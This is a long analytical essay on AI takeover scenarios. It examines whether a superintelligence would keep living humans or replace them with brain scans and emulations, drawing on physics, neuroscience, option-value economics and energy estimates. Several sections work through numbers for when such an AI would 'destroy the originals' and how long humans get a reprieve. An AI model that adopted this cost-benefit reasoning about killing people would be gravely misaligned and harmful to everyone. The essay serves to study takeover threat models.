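What humanity actually does next is the one thing that chaos prevents an AI from learning without living people. Most of the uses an AI might have for humans don't require that knowledge. They depend on evidence of the past or on regularities, which an AI can find in samples and repeated runs.

An AI with human opponents needs to predict what they will actually do, but only until it has removed them. After that, there would be no human future for it to predict wrongly, and it would lose only the answer to what people would have done. To preserve humanity for that reason, the AI would have to value the answer for its own sake, as Musk hopes it would, or have a customer who would accept only the real continuation of human history, not a plausible one.

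Dekan assumes an AI that wants to learn as much as possible. Such an AI would want this answer too, but it would also want to know the actual future of every storm and coral reef, and it could not use the same matter for everything. One reader who replied to Dekan classed humanity with rocks and astronomical objects, as relics that nobody designed to be worth studying. Dekan also assumes that the AI would prefer complex subjects. Chaos does not support that assumption, because chaos alone would give the AI as much reason to preserve the weather as to preserve humans.

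### Could quantum physics prevent a complete copy?

So far we have assumed that an AI could measure everything in a brain that affects behaviour. Aaronson asks whether the laws of physics allow this. He imagines a machine that copies all the relevant information from a woman's brain without harming her, then gives accurate probabilities for her later actions. The machine can use any technology consistent with known physics, and he argues that nobody yet knows whether it could exist.

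The possible obstacle is the no-cloning theorem, which proves that no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information in α and β. Suppose a machine could copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩. Quantum systems change linearly, so the same machine would have to turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

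α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two true copies of the qubit would instead be in the state

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These are different unless α or β is zero, so the machine fails on every other state.

The theorem might not matter in practice for brains. One possibility is what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", in which neurons and synapses contain everything relevant to memory and thought, and the quantum level adds only random noise with known probabilities. An AI could then copy the neurons and synapses and replace the noise with a random number generator. The other possibility is that some of the relevant information exists at such a small scale that measuring it would change it.

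Ordinary quantum randomness would not make people unpredictable in the relevant sense. A physicist can't say when a radioactive atom will decay but knows the probability exactly, and an emulation could reproduce that probability. Aaronson is interested in Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. He suggests that it might come from "freebits", qubits whose unknown states have survived since the early universe. A photon carrying a freebit might strike an electron in someone's brain and shift a few molecules near a sodium channel. This might open the channel and make a neuron fire, which would affect other neurons and eventually change the person's choice.

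For this to work, the photon would have to affect the brain's activity within a reasonable time. Aaronson thinks ten seconds would be acceptable and a year would not. The photon must also have no other large-scale effects, because the AI could measure those and infer the photon's state. Finally, its state must not come from an object, such as a laser or a star, that the AI could have measured earlier.

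Photons from the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, seem to meet most of these conditions. But they date from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and the hot matter that emitted them might count as a measurable source. And a person shielded from these photons in a deep mine would apparently become predictable. Aaronson raises both objections and says he remains sceptical of the whole picture.

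### Warm brains and quantum noise

A common reply is that brains are too warm and wet for delicate quantum states to last. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a neuron could be in a superposition, a combined quantum state, of firing and resting. About a million sodium ions cross the membrane when a neuron fires, so in a superposition each of these ions would be both inside and outside the cell, in positions about ten nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion records where the ion is and so destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence.

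Tegmark also examined microtubules, protein tubes inside cells where the physicist Roger Penrose and others have proposed that quantum computing takes place. He estimated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last between 10^−20 and 10^−13 seconds. Brain processes take about 10^−3 to 10^−1 seconds, at least ten billion times as long. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) also calls large-scale quantum coherence in the brain "very implausible".

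*Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski, disputes Tegmark's assumptions and claims that the corrected decoherence times would be long enough to matter. The three were defending a theory of consciousness that depends on this claim, but according to *Quantum Models of Mind*, they accept Tegmark's result for whole neurons.

Decoherence makes it very unlikely that people store memories in quantum states or think by quantum computation. Aaronson accepts both points, and they do not refute his argument, which requires only that the brain amplify a microscopic event. That event can lose its quantum character as soon as it has affected whether an ion channel opens.

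Ordinary noise is a bigger difficulty for Aaronson. Molecules constantly jostle every ion channel in the brain, so any of countless small disturbances could make a neuron near its threshold fire. One photon in an unknown state might change what the neuron does without much changing the probability that it fires. Aaronson replies that neurons have sharp thresholds, so most molecular changes make no difference but a few make a large one. Nobody has yet settled by experiment whether any of those few could shift the probabilities.

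The objection Aaronson considers most serious involves an AI that talks like a person but settles close decisions by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil is unpredictable in the Knightian sense, so is the AI. Yet an engineer could replace the gerbil with a random number generator without affecting the AI's intelligence. Aaronson replies that the gerbil is separate from the AI, whereas it may be impossible to remove the noise from a brain without damaging thought. If he is wrong, a superintelligence could replace the noise in an emulation with random numbers and still learn how the person reasons. It would lose only some accuracy in predicting her close decisions.

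A brain that cannot be copied might still be replaceable. Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state from one place to another by using up pairs of entangled particles, but the sender's measurement destroys the original. An AI that wanted a person's state and did not care about her survival could therefore, in principle, transfer it to another quantum system. It could not keep a backup, so, as with a living subject, it could never reset her exactly to an earlier state and repeat an experiment.

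A digital emulation might also be good enough without the quantum details. Aaronson (2016) concedes in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition* that futuristic scans could produce "extremely realistic copies" of people, even if the copies did not capture everything. He has also suggested teaching AIs to protect minds that no one can copy, because each has only one chance at life. That would give an AI a moral reason to preserve people, separate from anything it could learn from them. But he says in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* that being impossible to copy does not protect people from an AI that doesn't care whether they can be copied.

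### Would a copy that felt nothing leave something out?

An emulation could behave exactly like a person and still lack conscious experience. This wouldn't matter to an AI that wanted to forecast elections, but it would matter to one that wanted to know what pain is, or which physical systems can feel it. If that AI had replaced living people with emulations that felt nothing, it would have destroyed what it was trying to study.

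Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, implies that this would happen on ordinary computers. The theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Neurons in a brain are connected in dense loops, whereas each transistor in a conventional chip directly affects only a few others, whatever program the chip is running. An emulation would reproduce the brain's causal structure in software, but under the theory only the hardware's causal structure matters. The emulated woman would therefore say that her tooth hurt while having little or no conscious experience.

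Functionalists disagree, holding that a mental state is defined by its role: what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what it makes the person do. On this view, an emulation that reproduces the role of pain at the right level of detail also feels pain.

The philosopher David Chalmers supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. A surgeon replaces a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. His behaviour never changes, and he still says he sees a bright red apple. If his experience were fading, he would at some point see a dull pink while sincerely insisting that it was bright red, although nothing had gone wrong with his reasoning. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience stays the same. A supporter of integrated information theory can reply that the surgery changes the physical causes, so the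 experience may fade even though the man can't report it.

Dekan takes the functionalist side when he discusses what the novelist Iain M. Banks called the simming problem. In Banks's *The Hydrogen Sonata*, some questions require simulations so detailed that the simulated people are alive, and switching them off amounts to genocide. That concern would restrain an AI that cared about the copies. But the possibility of conscious copies weakens Dekan's case that an AI interested only in knowledge must keep the originals, because such copies would preserve human experience as well as behaviour. Dekan adds that destroying the simulations could erase valuable data, but the AI could save their states first.

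The functionalist answer also depends on how accurate the emulation is. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thinking is so disordered that it is unclear whether she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of adjustment, she seems to have fragmented experiences, like those of someone dreaming or psychotic. The example assumes strong scientific evidence that a perfect emulation would share its original's experiences, but Emma is far from perfect. An AI that studied her to understand human experience could be badly misled even if functionalism were true.

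An AI that was unsure which theory was right would have some reason to keep living brains. It might need only a few, and it would not need to give them ordinary lives. If integrated information theory is correct, the AI might not need brains at all, since it could build hardware whose physical connections resembled those between neurons.

Living subjects could help an AI test theories of consciousness, because it could anaesthetise them, stimulate parts of their brains and ask what they felt. But the AI would still rely on their reports and brain activity. An accurate emulation would give the same reports for the same internal reasons, so questioning the original could not establish whether the copy felt anything.

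## What does a one-time snapshot lose that continued observation would supply?

Living people could settle many questions that a snapshot leaves open, though not whether an AI's emulations feel anything. A snapshot contains only what its makers thought to measure, and once the originals are dead, nobody can compare the copies with them. A destructive scan records each brain at a single moment, so it does not show how that brain was changing. A snapshot of humanity also contains none of the people, ideas or customs that would have come later. An AI with running emulations can make up part of each loss by continuing to experiment on the copies.

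### Models that keep up with a living brain

In their 2026 review *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues ask how close researchers are to a digital twin of a human brain, meaning a model of one person's brain that changes as new measurements come in. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a twin's fidelity depends less on how many neurons a computer can simulate than on the measurements behind it. Those measurements need to have high resolution, cover the whole brain and be updatable.

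No existing method does all of this, since electron microscopy needs dead tissue and MRI is too coarse. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a human twin to combine microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI of the individual. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that they call today's brain models partial because the models reproduce some of a brain's structure or activity but don't continue to track it.

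*Digital twin brain simulator for real-time consciousness monitoring and virtual intervention* used electrical recordings from macaques' brains to update a model in real time, and tested whether the model's internal state followed changes in the animals' consciousness.

Medical researchers often use "digital twin" more loosely. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 studies that claimed to create or evaluate one. Only 18 met the US National Academies' definition, which requires a twin to represent a particular patient, take in new data from that patient and inform decisions about treatment. Another 87 described personalised models that were not updated, which makes them snapshots.

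Stanford University announced a much larger effort in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on the data. Because the model will learn from many people, it will represent the human brain in general more than any particular person's brain. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that nine days after the announcement, the team was still waiting for an ethics board to let it recruit participants.

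A twin has to track its original only while someone wants to predict the original's own future. A doctor choosing a drug for a patient next spring needs a model that has kept up with her illness. If a superintelligence has killed the patient, she has no future to predict, but its scan is still a record of her as she was when it scanned her. The scan's resolution and completeness matter whether or not she is alive. An AI that did not care about her future would still benefit from repeated measurements, because they would help it learn how brains change and check whether its copies were right.

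### Measurements nobody knew to take

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments that will each add a new area of mental function to the model. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The researchers will use the results to refine the model and design the next experiments. If the participants died after the first round, the researchers would have many hours of data on how people perceive scenes, but they could not run the other nine rounds on the same brains or follow up a surprising result.

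Modellers also leave things out deliberately. *Virtual brain twins* recommends making a model only as complex as a specific research or clinical question requires. This is good advice for a doctor who can call the patient back when the question changes, but it would be risky for an AI that is about to destroy the patient and could not collect the missing data later.

A running emulation makes up for much of this loss. The AI can play an emulated woman a piece of music written after her death, or silence a group of neurons that nobody was interested in when she was scanned. It doesn't need to have planned these experiments before the scan, because the scan recorded the parts of her brain they involve.

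It can't experiment on something that the emulation lacks. Suppose a person's response to frustration is

*R* = *ax* + *bz*,

where *x* is a property of her synapses that the scan recorded and *z* is the level of a signalling molecule that nobody knew about. An emulation that works well for the average person behaves as if *z* had its average value, *z̄*. For this woman its answer is therefore wrong by *b*(*z* − *z̄*). A million repetitions would give the same error every time. Nor could the AI discover her level of *z* by experimenting on the emulation, because nothing inside it corresponds to that level.

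Preserved tissue would protect the AI better than a digital file, because the AI could later test the tissue for things it hadn't known to measure. In 1959, more than twenty years before anyone described AIDS, doctors drew a blood sample in what is now Kinshasa. Decades later, researchers found HIV in it. An AI could likewise keep some preserved brains unscanned, in case it later learned of a molecule that mattered. It might then find out where the molecule was, but it would still need a working brain, or a good theory, to find out what the molecule did.

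### Checking copies against originals

The Stanford team plans to test its model on conditions left out of the training, on other groups' data, and against simpler models. One of the team's two scanners locates brain activity to about a millimetre but records timing poorly, while the other times activity to about a millisecond but locates it poorly. The team's "super-resolution hypothesis" is that a model forced to match data from both scanners, along with people's behaviour, might reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can, rivalling recordings from inside the brain. More scans of the same kind could not confirm this, so researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with electrode recordings from living brains.

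A model can match existing recordings closely without being able to predict new ones. In 2026 an international team published models of 6,986 people's brains, each divided into 90 regions. They adjusted each model until its simulated MRI signals resembled that person's scan. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports that personalised models fitted the recorded activity 12% better on average than models of groups. The team also compared the models with the volume of grey matter in each region, which it had not used to fit them. More than 90% of the participants with suitable data showed the expected positive relationship, which gives the models some independent support, though the average correlation was only 0.27. Some participants had dementia, but fitting their present scans does not show that the models can forecast their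 decline. UA.News' *Scientists create 6,986 digital brain models to study dementia* says the next step is to test whether the models predict changes over time or after treatment. Those tests will require further observation of living patients.

An AI could prepare for this by observing people for years before the scan, then setting aside some of the observations as a test. But a fixed test becomes less informative each time the AI uses it to choose between models. Suppose the AI sets aside 100 yes-or-no answers from one woman and tries 1,000 versions of her emulation on them. Even if every version only guesses, the best will probably get about 66 right, though it would get only about 50 right on 100 fresh questions. While the woman is alive, the AI can get fresh answers from her whenever it needs them.

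Comparing emulations can help to test them. If the AI builds two from the same scan by different methods and they disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both may omit the same molecule.

They can also reduce the number of experiments that need living subjects. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a model of a mouse's visual cortex that could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos. The neuroscientist Andreas Tolias, who led the work, suggests running many experiments on such a model and repeating only the most promising ones in a real brain. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects emulations to let researchers try some experiments digitally first, which would be especially useful in mental health research. *The coming decade of digital brain research* describes digital models as tools for testing current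 knowledge and predicting the effects of treatments, but says they will not replace basic research.

These scientists keep returning to real brains because they don't yet know when their models will fail. A superintelligence might learn this fairly quickly for ordinary questions. An emulation with error rate *f* has a (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent tests without a mistake. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of passing 3,000 tests is about 5%, so passing them all would be good evidence that the true rate was lower. An AI could run that many tests in a day by asking 300 people ten questions each. But the result would apply only to questions like those in the test. Asking people about their tastes in food would not show whether their emulations could predict how they would behave in a famine.

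### One look at each brain

Scanning that destroys the brain can be done only once, so it can't show how that brain changes over time. Scientists can partly get around this by comparing brains of different ages. IIT Madras (2026), an Indian engineering institute, has announced a project to map more than 100 whole postmortem brains, covering every stage of life from before birth to old age, in enough detail to show individual cells. The maps could reveal a great deal about how human brains typically develop, but each will show one person's brain at only one age.

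Comparing different people is also an inefficient way to measure small changes. Suppose a property of the synapses rises by about 1% a year with age and varies between people with a standard deviation of 20%. To estimate the yearly rise with a standard error of half a percentage point, the AI would need to compare about 3,200 people of one age with 3,200 people a year older. If it could measure the same people twice, a year apart, and their changes had a standard deviation of only 2%, it would need 16 people. These numbers are invented, but the advantage is general, because following the same people removes the differences that already existed between them.

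More scans would not solve every problem, because people of different ages were also born at different times. Suppose a trait *y* depends on both:

*y* = *a* × age + *b* × year of birth.

If the AI scans everyone in year *s*, each person's year of birth is *s* − age. Then

*y* = (*a* − *b*) × age + *bs*,

so even a perfect scan of all eight billion people would reveal only the difference between *a* and *b*. If older people are more cautious, the scans could not show whether age made them cautious or they grew up in more dangerous times. The AI could use old archives to investigate this. Otherwise it would have to leave some people alive and examine them, or scan them, years later.

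Because the AI can reset an emulation, it can get evidence it could not get by following living people. It can start a thousand copies of a woman from the same scan, put half of them through a bereavement, and run them all for ten years. It will then know how much the bereavement changed the emulated woman.

But every run depends on the update rules the AI put into the model. If those rules contain no process that causes dementia, nobody in an emulated town will develop it, however long the model runs. The AI might find this mistake by comparing the town with records of old people, but it could not find one that appears only at an age, or in conditions, that no record covers.

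### People and cultures that never came

A perfect record of everyone alive in 1700 would contain no jazz and no germ theory. An emulation of those people, run for three centuries in a realistic world, would probably arrive at something like germ theory, because bacteria would cause disease there too. It probably would not produce jazz, which grew out of particular communities in New Orleans and their histories, because small differences would soon have made the emulated world's history diverge from ours.

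Emulated societies could make many of the discoveries that later generations would have made, but a superintelligence has little need of humans for discoveries. It would be less able to replace things that depend on accident, such as languages, religions, jokes and family structures. It could produce new ones, possibly a great many, by running the same emulated society several times, but it would not learn which ones living people would have created.

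Such experiments require much more than scans of adults. An emulated couple can't have a child unless the AI also has a model of how a brain grows from an embryo, and the child needs a body, a language and other people to learn from. By the earlier estimate, the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations at once, the population of a large village. The AI would need far more hardware to simulate a civilisation. Otherwise, it would have to model most of the people crudely and would lose some of the interactions that produce new cultures.

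Keeping the living population would let an observer see its actual future without this modelling, but only as it happened. Even the most intelligent observer would have to wait until 2500 to learn what Icelandic sounds like then.

### The value of delay

Each of these losses gives a superintelligence a reason to hesitate before killing people. *Epistle to the Successor* made a similar case for caution when it asked a future AI to keep its options open. Economists call a more exact version of this idea quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to a paper by Henry from the same year.

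Suppose a government can build a dam that would permanently flood a valley. On present estimates, the dam is worth slightly more than the valley, but a survey due next year might show that the valley is worth much more than anyone thought. If the government builds now, it can't use that result, whereas if it waits, it can still build the dam if the survey doesn't show this, having lost only a year's benefits. Waiting may therefore be better even though building has the higher expected value today. The argument requires uncertainty, an irreversible act, and a chance to learn something before acting, but it doesn't require the government to dislike risk.

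A superintelligence deciding whether to replace people with copies would meet all three conditions, but it would differ from the government in how it gets information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assume the information will arrive whether or not development goes ahead. The AI would get some information only by scanning people, because it cannot test a scanning method without using it, and some only by leaving people alive for comparison. It could therefore learn most by scanning a few people and keeping the rest alive, at least for a time. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some of the standard conclusions need modification when a decision-maker can choose how much to develop, not just whether to develop. The AI could likewise choose how many people to keep, and that number would depend on the resources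 needed to keep them alive.

### An illustrative case

Suppose an AI has scanned humanity by a method that does not kill, and must decide whether to destroy the people it scanned. The method is imaginary and keeps the arithmetic simple. The AI estimates a 10% chance that the scan missed something worth 1,000 units to it. It can keep people alive during a check that would use up 20 units and find 99% of such omissions. While people are alive, it can repair any omission it finds with negligible further loss.

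If the AI destroys the originals at once, its expected loss is

0.10 × 1,000 = 100.

If it waits for the check, it pays 20 and keeps only the risk that an omission exists and the check misses it:

20 + 0.10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 21.

Waiting is much better. An AI that forgot it could learn from the check would destroy the originals immediately, because it would count waiting as 120, the same risk of 100 plus 20 for the delay. The chance to learn is worth 99, the difference between 120 and 21.

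Now suppose that the check finds nothing. The chance that an omission remains is

(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900. The remaining expected loss is 1.1, so even a perfect second check could not save the AI more than that, and it would again cost 20. The AI would destroy the originals.

Uncertainty about the copies would have given people a reprieve, which ended when the copies passed. If the check had found an omission, the AI would have repaired it and perhaps checked again, but a successful repair would also have ended the reprieve. An AI can stop calibrating its copies when the next check is worth less than the resources it would take, even if Dekan is right that it could never finish.

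In general, if *p* is the chance of an omission, *V* its value, *d* the share of omissions that a check finds and *c* the cost, a check is worthwhile when

*pdV* > *c*.

A better check therefore makes the first delay more valuable, but it can also shorten the delay. In the table, the other numbers stay the same, and each check is assumed to have an independent chance of finding an omission.

| Omissions found by each check | Checks worth making if none finds anything | Chance of an omission at the end | Expected loss, including checks |
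|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7% | 64 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.11% | 21 |

A check that finds 10% of omissions has an expected saving of 10, less than the 20 it takes to run, so the AI doesn't run it. A check that finds half of them leaves enough doubt to justify another check. People live longest in this example when the AI's tests are good enough to be worth running but too poor to remove that doubt. Better tests of brain emulations would make the copies more accurate, but they would also make it easier for the AI to discard the originals.

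### What could prolong the reprieve

The AI might not trust the 99% figure, because the check could miss an entire kind of omission, such as the unknown molecule in the earlier example. Repeating the same check would not help, but a different one might. If the AI gave the first check a 5% chance of being useless, the expected loss after a clean result would rise from 1.1 to about 6.6, still too little to justify spending another 20. A second, different check with the same power would become worthwhile only if the AI put that chance at about 18% or higher. A very cautious AI would keep people longer, but each new kind of test that the copies passed would weaken its reason to continue.

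New questions could have a more lasting effect, because a copy that answered last year's questions might not be able to answer this year's. Suppose that keeping people uses resources worth 20 a year, and that each year there is a chance *q* of a question that only living people could answer, with an answer worth 1,000. The AI should keep them as long as 1,000*q* is more than 20, or *q* is above 2%. If *q* stayed above 2%, the AI should keep them indefinitely.

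But the AI would also learn how often such questions arise. If it started by treating every value of *q* as equally likely, after *n* years without one, Laplace's rule would put the chance for the next year at 1/(*n* + 2), which falls to 2% after 48 years. This starting assumption favors humans, since it gives a 50% chance of such a question in the first year. An AI whose interests kept changing might keep finding new questions for much longer, while one that only wanted to make paperclips might run out before it finished scanning.

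A short test would miss errors that take decades to appear. An emulation might match a woman for a year and then age wrongly. Suppose half of the 10% chance of an omission comes from errors that show only after thirty years. After a clean one-year check, the AI would still face an expected loss of about 53. Keeping the originals for thirty more years at 20 a year would cost 600, so the AI would accept the risk and destroy them. It would wait only if keeping them cost less than about 1.7 a year. So a test that takes decades protects people only if keeping them costs very little or the possible loss is very large.

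If emulations drift, an AI has another reason to keep living people as a reference. In an earlier example, a group of synapses grew 0.01% too strong each day. The error would pass 5% after about 16 months, so an AI that could tolerate at most a 5% error would have to compare its emulations with living people at least that often. If the drift were regular, this would not protect people for long, because the AI could measure the drift, correct the rule that caused it and no longer need the comparison. It could also avoid most drift by returning each emulation to the original scan before every experiment.

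Drift would be a lasting problem only if an AI wanted to run its emulations for years without a reset and could not predict how their errors would change. Emulated people who had spent a century in a society of their own might behave strangely because their update rules were wrong, or because a century in that society would make anyone strange. To tell which explanation was right, the AI would need living people who had been through something similar. Ordinary people left to their own lives would not be much help, so the AI would have a reason to raise some living people inside the experiment.

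## Would records cost less than keeping some people alive?

The figure given so far for the resources that living people use, 20 units a year, is invented. A superintelligence would have to work out the real figure, and it could keep only some people alive, rather than everyone or no one.

| Policy | What the AI could learn | What it would miss | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store records and run nothing | Whatever it can read or infer from scans, genomes and archives | How anyone would respond to something new, unless it can infer this without running an emulation | Making the records |
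| Run emulations | Responses to new questions, with resets and repeats | Anything the scans or the update rules left out | Scanning, then computing |
| Keep a small living population | Fresh answers, checks on its emulations, how bodies and brains age | What most individuals and all large societies would have done | An enclosed habitat and food |
| Keep everyone | All of that, and the actual future of human societies | How history would have gone otherwise | A habitable planet |

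The AI could combine these policies, for example by archiving everyone's e-mails, emulating a few hundred people and keeping ten thousand alive. It could also store scans now and run them later, if the scans were good enough.

### The power needed to run a person

A human body uses about 100 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. By djbinder's estimate, an emulation needs around 20,000 H100-class chips, and each can draw 700 watts. That makes

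20,000 × 700 W = 14 MW,

or 140,000 times as much as the body. In five hours, the chips use as much energy as a body does in eighty years. Even at five times human speed, those five hours would provide only about one day of emulated life. An AI with more than a day's worth of questions for someone would therefore use less energy by keeping her body alive, if the body's own consumption were all that mattered.

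Stored records avoid most of this expense. A brain map that fills a hundred hard drives would use several hundred watts while the drives were spinning, more than the living person used, but no power while they were unplugged. The AI would only have to copy the data occasionally, before the drives failed.

The 14 megawatts also reflect the limits of today's chips, most of which are needed only for their memory. A human brain does the same job on about 20 watts, so no law of physics requires megawatts. Cutting 14 megawatts to 100 watts would take about 17 doublings in efficiency, or about 43 years at one doubling every two and a half years. A superintelligence designing its own hardware might need much less time.

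Keeping a person alive takes far more energy than her food contains. Crops might turn 1% of the light they receive into something edible, so an indoor farm would need about 10 kilowatts of light to feed her. If the AI instead left people on a habitable Earth, it would also have to leave them the sunlight. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts, which is 22 megawatts for each of eight billion people.

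| What counts as a living person's share | Power per person | Power of one emulation, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The energy her body uses | 100 W | 140,000 |
| The light for an indoor farm | 10 kW | 1,400 |
| An equal share of Earth's sunlight | 22 MW | 0.6 |

On the last line, the living person uses more power than the emulation. The AI gives up nothing by leaving people that sunlight until it has another use for it, as an AI expanding through the solar system eventually would. Keeping living subjects therefore takes the fewest resources in a small, enclosed colony. Lighting the farms for 10,000 people would take about 100 megawatts, as much as running seven emulations on today's chips.

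### Is sparing humanity a negligible expense?

In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to people who hope a superintelligence would leave humanity alone because the whole species needs so little. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, they point out, but you probably don't. Most people also never give the nearest anthill enough sugar to keep it well fed. Eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, which is very little for something that can harvest stars. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect an AI to withhold that power unless it cares more about human survival, or its consequences, than about any other use of the power.

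They also doubt that keeping people alive would continue to take so few resources. An AI would start on Earth, where the oceans could cool its computers and the ground could supply material for probes. Later it might build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun, which would leave Earth in the dark by default. To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to maintain a gap in the shell that followed Earth around its orbit, even though collectors nearer the Sun naturally orbit faster. It would also have to direct the collectors' waste heat away from Earth to avoid overheating it.

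In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving Earth its share of sunlight would reduce the AI's income by the same proportion as giving away $77 would reduce the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, and he would not pay $77 for a biscuit just because he wanted one.

An AI that values humans for information has some reason to spend resources on keeping them alive, but it could still find a better use for the same power. On today's chips, 800 gigawatts would run about 57,000 emulations. An AI that wanted controlled experiments might prefer those to eight billion people it could never reset, while an AI looking for very unusual people might not. Wanting information about people also won't lead an AI to keep them alive if a record supplies that information using fewer resources.

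Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would take so few resources that even a very weak motive would be enough for an AI to do it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecked the planet would take less, and keeping them only as emulations might take about a trillionth. Emulations take the least in his estimates because he assumes mature technology.

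Greenblatt thinks that what an AI would lose by keeping people alive is mostly time. Working around them might slow its expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The delay would matter much more to an impatient AI, or to several AIs racing one another for territory. Greenblatt adds that people and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities, even when doing so would take few resources, and an AI might not either.

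The open letter *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) estimates how much matter people would need. The International Space Station has a mass of about 300 tonnes and supports six people, but Turchin assumes that an AI could support each person with 10 tonnes. Housing all of humanity in space would then take around 100 billion tonnes, less than one part in 100 billion of the solar system's easily accessible solid matter. A small group could live in a base of a few thousand tonnes. Records would need even less, since Turchin expects a few milligrams of advanced storage to hold exabytes of data. At that density, two-petabyte brain maps of everyone alive would weigh tens of kilograms.

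Turchin concludes that killing people gains an AI less and less, as a share of what it has, the more it expands. One could object that a share is the wrong measure, because an advanced AI could also do more with each tonne. Which measure is right depends on what people teach it. Let *R* be the AI's total resources, *r* the part that people use, and *k* what the AI achieves with each unit. Keeping people then costs it *kr*. If their knowledge improves everything the AI does by a fraction *g*, it gains about *gkR* and should keep them when

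*g* > *r*/*R*.

This gets easier to satisfy as *R* grows, which supports Turchin. But if people can supply only an answer with a fixed value *V*, the AI should keep them when

*V* > *kr*,

and this gets harder as its technology improves. Lessons about how to deal with aliens might be useful in every colony the AI founds, so they could satisfy the first condition. The true story of the fall of the Bronze Age palaces probably has a fixed value. In both cases, only what people would add to the AI's records counts. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, technologically mature AIs would have no practical use for humanity at all, although ensuring its survival would by then be cheap.

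### How many people would be enough?

If the AI wants an average, it needs surprisingly few people. The standard error of an average from a random sample of *n* people is

σ/√*n*,

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. With 10,000 people, the error is 1% of σ, whether they represent a city or the whole species. Making the error ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many people. An AI that split its 10,000 people into a hundred groups, by age and country for instance, would know each group's average only to within 10% of σ.

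Rare traits require many more. If one person in a million has a trait, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^*n*,

which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3 million. One case may not reveal much, and a 95% chance of at least ten cases would take nearly 16 million people. Feeding 3 million people from indoor farms would take 30 gigawatts of light, as much power as 2,100 emulations.

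The AI could avoid most of this by searching before it chose whom to keep. A one-in-a-million trait occurs in about 8,000 people alive now. If the trait showed up in a genome or a medical record, the AI could find those people and keep a few dozen of them. It would need the 3 million only for traits it did not yet know how to look for, such as resistance to a disease that had not yet appeared. Even then, frozen cells from everyone might be enough if the trait worked at the level of cells.

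Random sampling doesn't help when the AI needs a particular person. A random sample of 10,000 people out of eight billion has a one in 800,000 chance of including the retired engineer who remembers why her team abandoned a training method, so the AI would have to choose her specifically to get her memories.

A random sample would also be a poor substitute for a society. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so a random sample of 10,000 people worldwide would probably include no Icelanders. Most of them could not talk to one another, and none would have their families, employers or courts. The AI could learn about their individual responses but very little about how Icelandic changes or how a parliament loses its authority.

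It could keep whole communities instead, say 20 villages of 500 people. But neighbours resemble one another, so each extra villager adds less information about humanity in general. If *m* is the number of people in each village and ρ is the correlation between two people from the same village, then *n* villagers are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

people chosen at random. With a ρ of 0.05, the 10,000 villagers are worth only 385, and the error in an average rises from 1% of σ to about 5%. For questions about villages, the sample size is 20. For questions about cities, empires or world religions, it is zero. The AI could learn about those only from old records, from emulated societies, or by leaving a very large population in place.

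### What stored collections fail to preserve

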